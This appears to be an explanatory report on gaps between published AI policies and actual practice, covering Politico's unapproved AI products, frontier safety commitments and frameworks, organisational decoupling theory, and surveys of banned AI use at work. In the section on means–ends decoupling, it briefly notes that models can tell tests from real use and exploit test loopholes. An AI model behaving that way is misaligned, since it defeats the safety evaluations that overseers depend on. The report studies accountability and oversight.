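# Gaps between public AI policies and internal practice in companies and AI labs

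## What decoupling means and which AI promises it concerns

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) write rules about who may use it and for what. The companies that build the most capable AI models publish promises about how they will test those models and keep them safe. Anyone can read these statements, but it is often hard to tell from outside whether the organisations act on them.

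The news publisher Politico is a plain case. Its 2024 contract with the PEN Guild, the union of its US journalists, required management to give 60 days' notice, and bargain, before introducing AI tools that would materially change the journalists' work. Any AI used in newsgathering had to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight. That summer Politico posted AI-written "Live Summaries" of the Democratic National Convention on its homepage without human editing. It also gave paying subscribers a tool that generated policy reports without editorial review. The union got no notice of either. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). This is the winning side's account, but management disputed none of it in its reply, which Ponsford (2025) printed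 in full in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*: "We respect the decision that was made."

In organisational theory, decoupling is a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does. Theorists usually trace it to the search for legitimacy, which means being accepted as proper by those whose support the organisation needs. It comes in two forms. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but carries out only part of it, or none. Politico's contract and its two AI products fit that description. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, but the policy fails to achieve its stated purpose.

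Means–ends decoupling can arise in the safety testing of AI models. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release, and does so. The tests may still miss a dangerous capability, because models have become better at telling a test from real use and some exploit loopholes in the tests. If the developer then releases the model, it has kept its promise without making the public safer. Bromley and Powell (2012) argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that means–ends decoupling had become more common and more consequential than policy–practice decoupling, and that it was overlooked because decoupling was usually pictured as a policy nobody follows. Records of conduct can establish policy–practice decoupling, but establishing means–ends decoupling requires evidence about results.

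Researchers have applied both ideas to AI companies. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of people who do ethics work inside technology firms, describes employees who try to close the gap instead of serving as "ceremonial props". Closing the gap is called recoupling, and it can happen when practice improves to match the policy or when the organisation lowers the policy to match the practice. Politico eventually changed its practice. After months of talks, it agreed to shut down both products, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

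A related, more accusatory term is "ethics washing". *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, argues that the fault lies in never turning published principles into regular practice, not in publishing them.

### What decoupling is not

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article with quotations that an AI tool had fabricated. The site has a written rule against publishing AI-generated material unless it is clearly labeled and presented as a demonstration. Two days later the editor withdrew the article. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) admitted the breach and reported that a review of recent work had found no other cases. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) reports that the site then fired the reporter. In this case, one employee broke a rule that management enforces.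 If the review had found a dozen such articles that editors had approved, it would have suggested a gap between the site's policy and its usual practice.

The reporter described the mistake as an honest error. While working from bed with a fever, the reporter had wanted an AI tool to extract exact passages from a blog post, but got a paraphrase and did not check it against the original. Such errors are weak evidence of whether an organisation means its policy, and how it responds once it learns of them is better evidence. The Politico case looks worse by that measure, because the arbitrator found that Live Summaries with factual errors stayed up uncorrected.

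Some promises are too vague to break. In 2023 leading AI developers made eight commitments to the US government (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). The seventh is to "prioritize research on societal risks", and the eighth is to build AI that helps with "society's greatest challenges". It is hard to think of conduct that would breach either one. A company with one researcher on societal risks and a company with a hundred could both claim to have complied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar vagueness in company safety frameworks, which look far more exact. Most of the twelve companies studied attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to serious steps like pausing development, which makes it difficult for outsiders to determine whether a company kept its word. Critics can fairly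 object to such wording, which may well be deliberate, but it does not establish a gap between the promise and the conduct.

A company's silence about a model does not establish a gap between policy and practice either. The sixth White House commitment is to publish reports on new models, but it covers only significant public releases of models more powerful than any already on the market. Companies also use models in-house before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, a practice known as internal deployment. A developer could run a powerful unreleased model inside the company for months, publish nothing about it, and still keep this commitment. If the public ought to know about such use, the problem is that the promise is too narrow.

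### A test in four parts

These distinctions suggest that a charge of decoupling must include a dated promise, an identified practice that the promise covers, evidence that the practice took place, and evidence that the organisation knew of the gap or tolerated it.

The date of a promise matters because companies rewrite their promises. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists nine versions up to 3.4, four of them from February to May 2026. Conduct in 2024 has to be judged against the text in force at the time, and it is easy to mistakenly apply wording that the company had already deleted or had not yet written.

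Politico passes all four parts, though the last, that management knew, takes some argument. The contract dates from 2024, the two products have names, and the arbitrator established how they ran. The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, and the Live Summaries appeared again at the vice-presidential debate that October. At the hearing, Politico's editors argued that AI experiments should not have to meet the contract's editorial standards, as Roush (2025) reports in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*. They did not plead ignorance. The dispute was therefore partly about what the promise covered, which an arbitrator had to settle. On the published facts, Ars Technica passes the first three parts and fails the fourth.

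The test for decoupling asks for knowledge or tolerance of the gap rather than intent to deceive, because requiring proof of a plan would exclude every gap that arose without one. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. It found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes simply emerged. The test still requires knowledge or tolerance because it would otherwise include Ars Technica. Where the evidence supports only the first three parts of the test, "breach" is the accurate word.

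### Restrictions on AI use

The promises fall into two groups. The first restricts the use of AI, mostly at work. Some employers ban AI tools outright, while others allow only those on an approved list. Disclosure rules, common in journalism, require a writer or publisher to tell readers when AI had a part in the work. These rules can vary within a single company. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that at McClatchy, a US newspaper chain, whether an article discloses the use of the company's AI tool depends on whether the newsroom has a union and what the union contract says.

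Whether breaking a rule counts as decoupling can depend on whom the rule binds. A ban on chatbots binds staff, and staff who break it are engaging in shadow AI, the use of AI tools that the employer has forbidden or not approved. This becomes decoupling only if the employer knows about it and lets it continue. The Politico contract bound management, and management itself broke it.

### Safety commitments by AI developers

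The other family consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises about the safety of AI models that no law obliges a company to make. Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined in September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (PYMNTS, *Apple Signs Biden Administration’s Commitment for AI Safety*).

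The signatories also promised to let internal and outside testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They agreed to share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images, and protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The commitments stay in force until regulations on substantially the same issues replace them.

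The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the UK and South Korean governments. Nine of the first sixteen signatories had already signed the White House commitments. The newcomers were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, China's Zhipu, and xAI from the United States. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), which gives the full text, goes much further than the White House document. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Each also promised to publish a safety framework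 before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

That last promise is unusually easy to check, since it only requires seeing whether the document exists. By late 2025, four more companies had joined, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the twenty that had still published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

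The other twelve had each published a frontier safety framework, which sets out how a developer will test its most capable models and what it will do when they reach set danger levels. The core commitments in most frameworks are conditional. For example, one threshold in OpenAI's framework is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that crosses this threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At a higher threshold, safeguards must be in place while the model is still in development.

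METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies. All contain some measures against misuse of a released model. Nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. By METR's count, the four without conditions for halting development were those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, although all four companies had promised in Seoul to stop developing a model in the extreme case. Precise-looking text can also be noncommittal. The xAI framework, for example, covers quantitative thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

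In California, frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, because a state law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues note that each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Their joint commitment has four points and centres on independent audits and internal controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan,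 2026). Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these deadlines.

In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA objected that the text lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The ten Dumfries House Principles followed in Britain in early December. Their signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft (LaCasse, 2026, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

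### Why the practice is hard to see

Politico's conduct came to light because the summaries were on a public homepage and a union had the right to take management to arbitration. But outsiders cannot see whether an AI developer restricts access to its model weights, or who overruled whom after a bad test result. They mostly rely on the system card, a document in which the developer itself reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Under the Seoul text, companies may also withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company initially decides for itself which details qualify.

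The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) found that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remain limited because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standardised external audits exist. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), which summarises an earlier instalment of the same project, calls the commitments "difficult to verify externally". Verification here means using evidence beyond the company's own word to establish whether it kept a promise.

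When an employer bans staff from using AI tools, even the employer may not know whether they comply, because workers who break the rule have every reason to hide it. Surveys only partly solve this problem. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten UK workers told Deloitte they had used an AI tool their employer bans or would disapprove of. Udinmwen's *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers in a PagerDuty survey admitted secretly using banned tools. The wide gap between these figures is a reminder that actual use has to be inferred from what workers say.

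Every other kind of evidence has a similar limit. The fourth part of the test, what the organisation knew, is usually the hardest to establish. Evidence of it tends to come from insiders or from proceedings that compel an answer.

| Kind of evidence | What it observes directly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Workers' answers about their own AI use | Whether the answers are true; what management knew |
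| Detection studies | Signs of AI in finished text | Who used the tool, and how |
| Interviews and implementation studies | Insiders' accounts of daily work | How far the accounts hold elsewhere |
| Scorecards | What companies disclose | What they do and do not disclose |
| Comparison of document versions | Changes in the wording of a promise | Whether conduct changed with it |
| Case records | One promise beside one course of conduct | How typical the case is |
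| Inspections and insider reports | Systems, records and decisions within the person's reach | Everything beyond that reach |
| Legal proceedings | Documents and testimony that the parties produce | Matters outside the dispute |

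## Why organisations adopt rules they do not follow: theory and tests in other industries

Decades before any company wrote an AI policy, sociologists had a theory of why organisations adopt rules they do not follow. The standard account in the 1970s held that companies, schools and hospitals have departments, procedures and written policies because these coordinate the work. But researchers who looked inside organisations repeatedly found that staff often broke the rules, many decisions were never carried out, and inspections were too vague to coordinate much. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why modern societies have so much formal structure if it does so little to coordinate work. Most research on decoupling, the gap between formal rules and actual practice, starts from their answer.

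### Why a gap can be useful

Meyer and Rowan argue that, over time, a society settles on ideas of what a proper organisation has. A university has certain departments, a large firm has a personnel office, and once pollution becomes a public issue, a manufacturer has an environmental programme. They call these ideas "myths", meaning that people take them for granted whether or not they work. Public opinion, the professions, the law and the courts all press organisations to conform. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, and with it resources and a better chance of survival, even if the new office or policy doesn't improve its work.

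Problems arise when an organisation applies the rules it has adopted to its daily work. General rules don't always fit particular cases, so a mandated curriculum may not suit the pupils in a given class. Some rules cost money, such as a requirement that a bus company run a route hardly anyone uses. Outsiders also make incompatible demands, and an organisation that tries to satisfy them all ends up with programmes that compete for authority over the same decisions.

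The organisation could refuse the demands, but it would lose the support that comes with meeting them. It could follow every rule rigidly and shut out the people it deals with, but they would soon lose faith in it. It could admit that its rules do not fit its work, but that would destroy the legitimacy the rules were meant to provide. It could promise reform, but that would concede that the present arrangements are defective.

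An organisation can avoid these problems by decoupling, which means keeping its formal structure on display while letting people do the work as circumstances require. Managers delegate to professionals without supervising them closely, state goals vaguely, and avoid collecting figures that would show how well the organisation is doing. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates.

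Organisations can maintain a gap between their rules and their practice because staff and outsiders trust that employees are doing their jobs properly. Inspection could expose the gap, so organisations keep inspections rare or make them ceremonial. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and governments often accept credentials at face value, because doing so is more stable and predictable than checking. This suggests that the bodies best placed to check voluntary pledges may also prefer not to.

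Organisations can decouple their rules from their practice without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan insist that the confidence such organisations generate is "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things work. This is a further reason to leave deceit out of the definition of decoupling.

Meyer and Rowan expected the gap between formal structure and actual work to be wider in some organisations than in others. Customers and governments can inspect a car, so a carmaker has to keep its structure fairly close to its work. An organisation whose output is hard for outsiders to judge depends more on their confidence. Meyer and Rowan's examples are schools, government bureaucracies and research and development units, and an AI lab is largely a research and development unit.

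### Following the rule and missing the goal

The 1977 paper mostly concerns policies that people ignore. Ignoring a policy has since become harder, because organisations face more pressure to measure, audit and report. According to *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, organisations that respond by monitoring activities whose results are hard to trace become more complicated internally, reform themselves constantly, and often divert resources from their core goals.

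Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, explains why better enforcement may not help. A field is opaque when observers have trouble seeing what organisations do, linking what they do to its effects, and measuring the results. Opacity makes it easy to sign up to a standard and change nothing, so the people who run the standard write concrete, uniform rules, attach strong incentives to them and spread "best practices". These measures get members to comply, but uniform rules don't suit every circumstance, and they discourage members from using their own judgement. Reducing the decoupling of policy from practice therefore worsens the decoupling of practice from the standard's goals.

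The same trade-off could easily arise in AI if a law prescribed a fixed list of safety tests, since the list would be simple to enforce but could omit a test for the ability that mattered. Wijen thinks standard-setters can reduce the trade-off but not remove it, for instance by getting members to care about the goal itself and by allowing special rules for special circumstances. The argument is conceptual, and Wijen illustrates it with sustainability standards such as those for timber and sea fish. Some studies of these standards find benefits, while others find little effect, none, or a negative one.

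### Plans that stayed on paper

For years the evidence on decoupling came mainly from case studies. These can establish that a gap exists, but they are poorly suited to explaining why one organisation has a gap while another, under the same pressure, does not. Explaining that requires records of both policy and conduct at many organisations. Such records were available for executive pay. In the 1980s investors wanted chief executives to have more at stake in their companies' performance, and boards responded with long-term incentive plans, which tie part of an executive's pay to results over several years.

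*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades. A substantial number adopted a long-term incentive plan for their chief executive and then used it little or not at all. This was most common where the chief executive was powerful or the company had been performing poorly. Early adopters were more likely to want the plan for its stated purpose, while later ones seem to have wanted the legitimacy that such plans had come to bring.

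In a later paper, *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) report that companies granted nothing under 54% of the incentive plans the two researchers had documented. The paper mainly concerns share buybacks. In a buyback plan, the board authorises the company to purchase a stated number of its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders and leaves executives with less to spend. The 412 large and medium-sized US companies in the sample adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years.

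Companies with a plan outstanding bought an average of 9% of the shares available under it each year. At that pace, a company would have bought less than half of them after five years.

Westphal and Zajac measured the chief executive's power over the board to explain the differences between companies. Their index combined how long the executive had served compared with the directors, the proportion of directors appointed after the executive took office, whether the executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their plans. The effect was statistically detectable but small. A one-unit rise in the index, roughly one standard deviation, went with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in the yearly purchase rate.

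Connections between boards mattered more. Sharing directors with companies that had fully carried out their buyback plans, rather than with companies that had bought nothing, made a difference of about two percentage points a year, which is large against an average of nine. Companies that had left their own incentive plans unused also bought back fewer shares. Westphal and Zajac interpret this to mean that executives learn, from experience and from one another, that an unused plan does them no harm.

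They had reason to think so. In earlier work, Westphal and Zajac had found that share prices rose after a company announced an incentive plan, whether or not it then used the plan. Prices could rise even if some investors doubted an announcement, because those investors still had to guess whether others doubted it too, and past announcements had reliably pushed prices up. Finance researchers had not considered that buyback plans might go unused either, so few people had a reason to check.

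A buyback plan is not a promise, because it names a number of shares but no date and does not oblige the company to buy any. Many of these plans would therefore fail the first part of the four-part test for decoupling. Yet investors rewarded the announcements as if they were commitments. AI safety frameworks that say a company "may consider" pausing development can have a similar effect, since readers may give the company credit for a commitment that the text does not contain.

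### The chemical industry's pledge

The nearest precedent for the AI safety pledges is Responsible Care, a programme of the US chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the proportion of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the accidents of careless ones. In October 1989 the industry's trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the programme and required every member to adopt it. Trade associations do not usually regulate their own members, but Nash finds environmental codes of this kind in industries that citizens and government see as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

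Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. It prescribed activities but did not specify results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not say how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to verify it. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel members who persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

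In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) could compare firms' Responsible Care pledge with their conduct because US manufacturers have had to report each plant's toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. The study covers 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Participants tended to be large and owned about a third of the plants.

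Because chemicals differ in the harm they do, King and Lenox weighted 246 of them by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They added up the weighted amounts to get each plant's emissions, E. Because big plants emit more than small ones, they then estimated E*, the emissions to expect from a plant of that size in that line of business. The difference, E − E*, is positive for a plant that is dirtier than its peers and negative for one that is cleaner. Averaging the difference over a firm's plants and tracking it from year to year shows whether the firm is gaining on its competitors or falling behind.

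Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. They had a lot to gain, because a shared label made it harder for outsiders to tell good performers from bad ones, which King and Lenox compare to a smoke screen. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

The study's evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement is weaker than its evidence that the programme did not speed it up. King and Lenox also ran a stricter model that compared each firm with itself over time, and in it the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That model can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period. The difference could also have an innocent explanation, such as members reporting their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

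Over the same decade the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mainly among firms outside the programme, while members kept improving at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, a pledge can do some good even when its signatories do not change their behaviour, and an industry's overall progress is poor evidence that they are honouring it.

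By 2002 the association had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In an interview for Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that credited the research with a direct part in the reform. By that account, practice had lagged behind the pledge for a decade before outsiders with data helped to force a change.

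### Watchers and penalties

King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions for Responsible Care's poor results. They acknowledge that a single programme cannot prove this, so they compare it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear operators formed after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation limited the economic competition between them. It also had a government regulator behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

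The two programmes differed in several ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of sanctions. The comparison does suggest that sanctions should come from the "informed outsiders" King and Lenox propose, people independent enough to penalise a company and well enough informed to know when it deserves it. A trade association is informed but not independent, and antitrust law also limits how far competitors may punish one another. Newspapers, though independent, seldom have the information.

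Steady inspection, however, seems to make self-regulation work better than threatening organisations when they sign up. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to finding and reporting their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had poor compliance records.

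### Who joins late, and who works inside

Late adopters of incentive plans more often adopted them only symbolically, and a similar pattern appears in environmental policy. Under Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme, US electric utilities agreed with the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) found that utilities that joined early were more likely to cooperate in substance, while late joiners were more likely to cooperate only symbolically. They attribute this to the different pressures on the two groups. An earlier version of the paper explains it as free riding, in which newcomers benefit from a programme's established reputation without making the effort it requires.

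Responsible Care does not fit this pattern well. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms into the programme after 1990, and the firms that joined later looked much like existing members. Both this result and Delmas and Montes-Sancho's may be right, because King and Lenox tested what kind of firm joined, while Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied how firms behaved after joining.

These studies mostly observe organisations from outside, but outside pressure only partly explains whether organisations follow the rules they adopt. *From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) follows a government agency in a post-Communist country from the inside. Its leaders adopted a formal budgeting procedure that they disliked on ideological grounds, and went on allocating money in the old way. They hired people to keep up the appearance of following the procedure, and these people believed in it. As the new employees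 gained influence, the agency began to use the procedure in practice.

The case covers only one agency, and the outcome could have been different if the new staff had left or never reached positions of power. Still, it shows how a gap can close without an inspector, which the large samples do not. It also gives some support to Meyer and Rowan's remark about committed staff working behind the scenes. The interview studies bear on whether ethics and safety teams in AI companies play a similar part.

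### The case for promising too much

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) defend some gaps between what companies say about corporate social responsibility (CSR) and what they do. If a company could announce only what it already does, they argue, it could never publicly commit to doing better. Stating an ideal it does not yet meet gives employees and critics something to hold the company to, and its practice may then improve. Denouncing every such gap as hypocrisy may lead companies to promise less.

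An aspirational promise and a ceremonial one look the same when a company makes them and differ only in what follows. Seven years of emissions data after the launch of Responsible Care show no sign that the promise improved signatories' performance. In the agency Tilcsik studied, practice did catch up with the procedure, but only after people who believed in it had gained influence. A promise can therefore improve practice when somebody has the means to insist that it be kept, but there is little reason to expect improvement without such a person.

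The aspirational defence also suits some promises better than others. It can cover pledges to build up security or improve testing, because a company can be sincerely working towards a goal it has not yet reached, as with a promise to cut emissions by half. It cannot excuse crossing a line that the company said it would not cross. A company that promised at Seoul to hold back a model that is too risky, and then releases one, has not made partial progress towards keeping its promise.

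The worry about teaching companies to promise less has some empirical support. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, studied community policing in a nationwide panel of US law enforcement agencies. Outsiders can see much of what police officers do, so an agency cannot easily claim one thing and do another. Desai argues that organisations in this position sometimes decouple in reverse, carrying on a practice but avoiding a formal policy for it so that nobody comes to expect it and they can drop it later.

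In Desai's data, police agencies that used a practice more were more likely to have a formal policy for it, but the link was weaker where agencies faced competing outside pressures. Desai found no support for the idea that powerful stakeholders could push agencies into writing policies faster as a practice became more common. Police departments differ greatly from software companies, so the result may not carry over. If it does, a missing policy is weak evidence of bad practice. An AI company might restrict access to its models quite strictly and say nothing about it, because a written rule would also limit what it could do later.

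### How AI companies differ

The most obvious difference is that AI developers' conduct is harder to measure. King and Lenox had ten years of emissions reports that the law required every sizeable plant to file, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. No comparable record exists of what AI developers do before they release a model. Outcomes are also harder to measure. King and Lenox used routine pollution instead of chemical accidents, which are too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance. Promises about the most serious AI risks are meant to prevent rare accidents, and it is not clear what routine outcome could be measured in their place.

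There are only a few leading AI developers, as with nuclear operators and unlike chemical companies, which should make it easier for them to watch one another. They also share a reputation, since an accident at one company would probably bring regulation on all of them. But AI developers compete hard, whereas the nuclear operators competed little, and a company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to one that does not. A chemical company can often cut its emissions and still sell the same product, but an AI model's dangerous capability may also be its valuable one. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them.

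The organisations Meyer and Rowan described adopted rules that came from outside and often fitted badly. AI developers have less excuse for a poor fit, because they write their own safety frameworks and choose their own thresholds. They can also rewrite the rules, as Anthropic often has, and a company that can quickly weaken a promise has less need to break it. Quick revision is also a problem for the hopeful view, because the believers in Tilcsik's study needed years to gain influence, and an AI promise may not last that long.

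In the 1977 account, the organisation shields its daily work from outsiders, whereas employees who use AI despite a ban, a practice known as shadow AI, hide their work from the organisation itself. The theory still partly applies, since a manager who likes the faster results may find it convenient not to ask how an employee produced them.

### Four predictions

The studies from other industries suggest four predictions about AI companies, and each could turn out to be wrong.

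The theory predicts that companies will keep promises outsiders can check, such as publishing a framework, more often than promises about what happens in private, such as protecting model weights. Counting known breaches would be a misleading test, because people find breaches mainly where they can look, so the promises that are easiest to check could appear to be the worst kept. A fair test needs evidence from inside companies, such as inspections, insiders' reports and court documents. The prediction would fail if that evidence showed that companies keep their promises about private conduct just as often.

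Companies will probably also keep their promises more often once someone outside can inspect their conduct and penalise them. The cleanest test is to compare a company's conduct before and after a promise becomes law, which California's SB 53 makes possible for safety frameworks. Short and Toffel's results suggest that such a study should track how closely the state inspects companies as well as how large its fines are. If Wijen is right, compliance could improve after such a law without safety improving, so the study would need to measure both.

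The theory predicts that companies that join a pledge late will do less to carry it out than those that joined at the start. The Seoul commitments allow a very rough first check. METR lists six signatories without a framework. Two of them, 01.AI and MiniMax, were among the four companies that joined later, and the other four were among the original sixteen. Half of the latecomers therefore lacked a framework, compared with a quarter of the founders. This fits the prediction, but one more framework from a latecomer would have made the proportions equal, and the latecomers had also had less time to publish one. A better test would compare companies at the same interval after signing and look at what they did as well as what they published.

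The last prediction is that a gap is more likely to close where employees who believe in the promise have power over decisions, such as the authority to delay a release, and more likely to widen when they lose that power or leave. The order of events matters because an existing gap may itself cause safety staff to resign. The prediction would gain support if a company kept its promise while the promise's advocates had authority and began to break it after they had gone. If companies kept their promises equally well with and without such people, the outside pressures would explain their behaviour, and it would make little difference who runs the safety team.

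## Surveys and detection studies of AI use against the rules

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, found that 44% of employees who use AI at work admitted to using it in ways that break policies or guidelines. KPMG has since cited the figure as a sign of widespread shadow AI.

The study anonymously surveyed 32,352 workers in 47 countries, drawn from commercial research panels that broadly match each country's population by age, sex and region. The researchers asked how often they had used AI at work in ways that contravene policies or guidelines. Of the workers, 56% answered "never", 13% "rarely", and 31% "sometimes" or more often. The 44% who did not answer "never" therefore include people who may have done it only once. They may also include people with no employer, since 16% of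 the sample were self-employed and 7% owned a business. But the researchers warn that their figures may be too low, because people tend to give answers that make them look good even in an anonymous survey.

Among respondents who used AI, 56% had used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, and 48% had put company information such as sales figures or customer data into a public AI tool.

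### More rule-breakers than rules

KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025), a brochure on managing the problem, prints the 44% alongside the study's finding that only 41% of employees report that their organisation has a policy on generative AI use. The original study shows why the two figures do not mean, as they seem to, that more people break AI rules than have rules to follow.

The 44% is a share of AI users only. Another 27% of employees never intentionally use AI at work, so if 44% of the remaining 73% have contravened a policy, that is 32% of all employees. The study gives the 41% as a share of employees, without limiting it to AI users. (If the policy question also went only to AI users, this correction disappears, but the next two remain.)

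The 41% also excludes the 6% of employees who said their organisation had a policy banning generative AI, because it counts only those with a policy guiding its use. Another 34% said there was no policy, and 19% did not know.

More importantly, the question about contravening policies covered more than AI policies. A worker who pastes a customer list into a chatbot may break a confidentiality rule that predates chatbots. The study's breakdown suggests that this is common. It compares how often AI users under each kind of policy admitted to "such behaviors", which seems to include uploading company data or copyrighted material as well as contravening policies in general. A third of those whose employer had no generative AI policy admitted to such behaviors. Multiplying each group's rate by its size gives a rough estimate of how many admissions it accounts for.

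| Employer's policy on generative AI | Share of employees | Share of AI users admitting to contraventions | Contribution to the total (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans it | 6% | 67% | 4.0 |
| Guides its use | 41% | 56% | 23.0 |
| None | 34% | 33% | 11.2 |
| Worker does not know | 19% | 38% | 7.2 |
| Total | 100% | | 45.4 |

The total is close to the published 44%, although the calculation assumes that AI users are split among the four groups in the same proportions as employees generally. On these figures, workers under a ban account for only about 9% of the admissions, while those who report no policy, or do not know of one, account for about 41%.

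The 44% is therefore a poor guide to how often workers break AI bans. The 67% is probably too high, because it leaves out workers who obey a ban by not using AI at all. For example, if 100 people work under a ban and 50 of them never use AI, 67% of the other 50 is about 34 people who admit to breaking it. The true rate would then be about 34%, half the published one.

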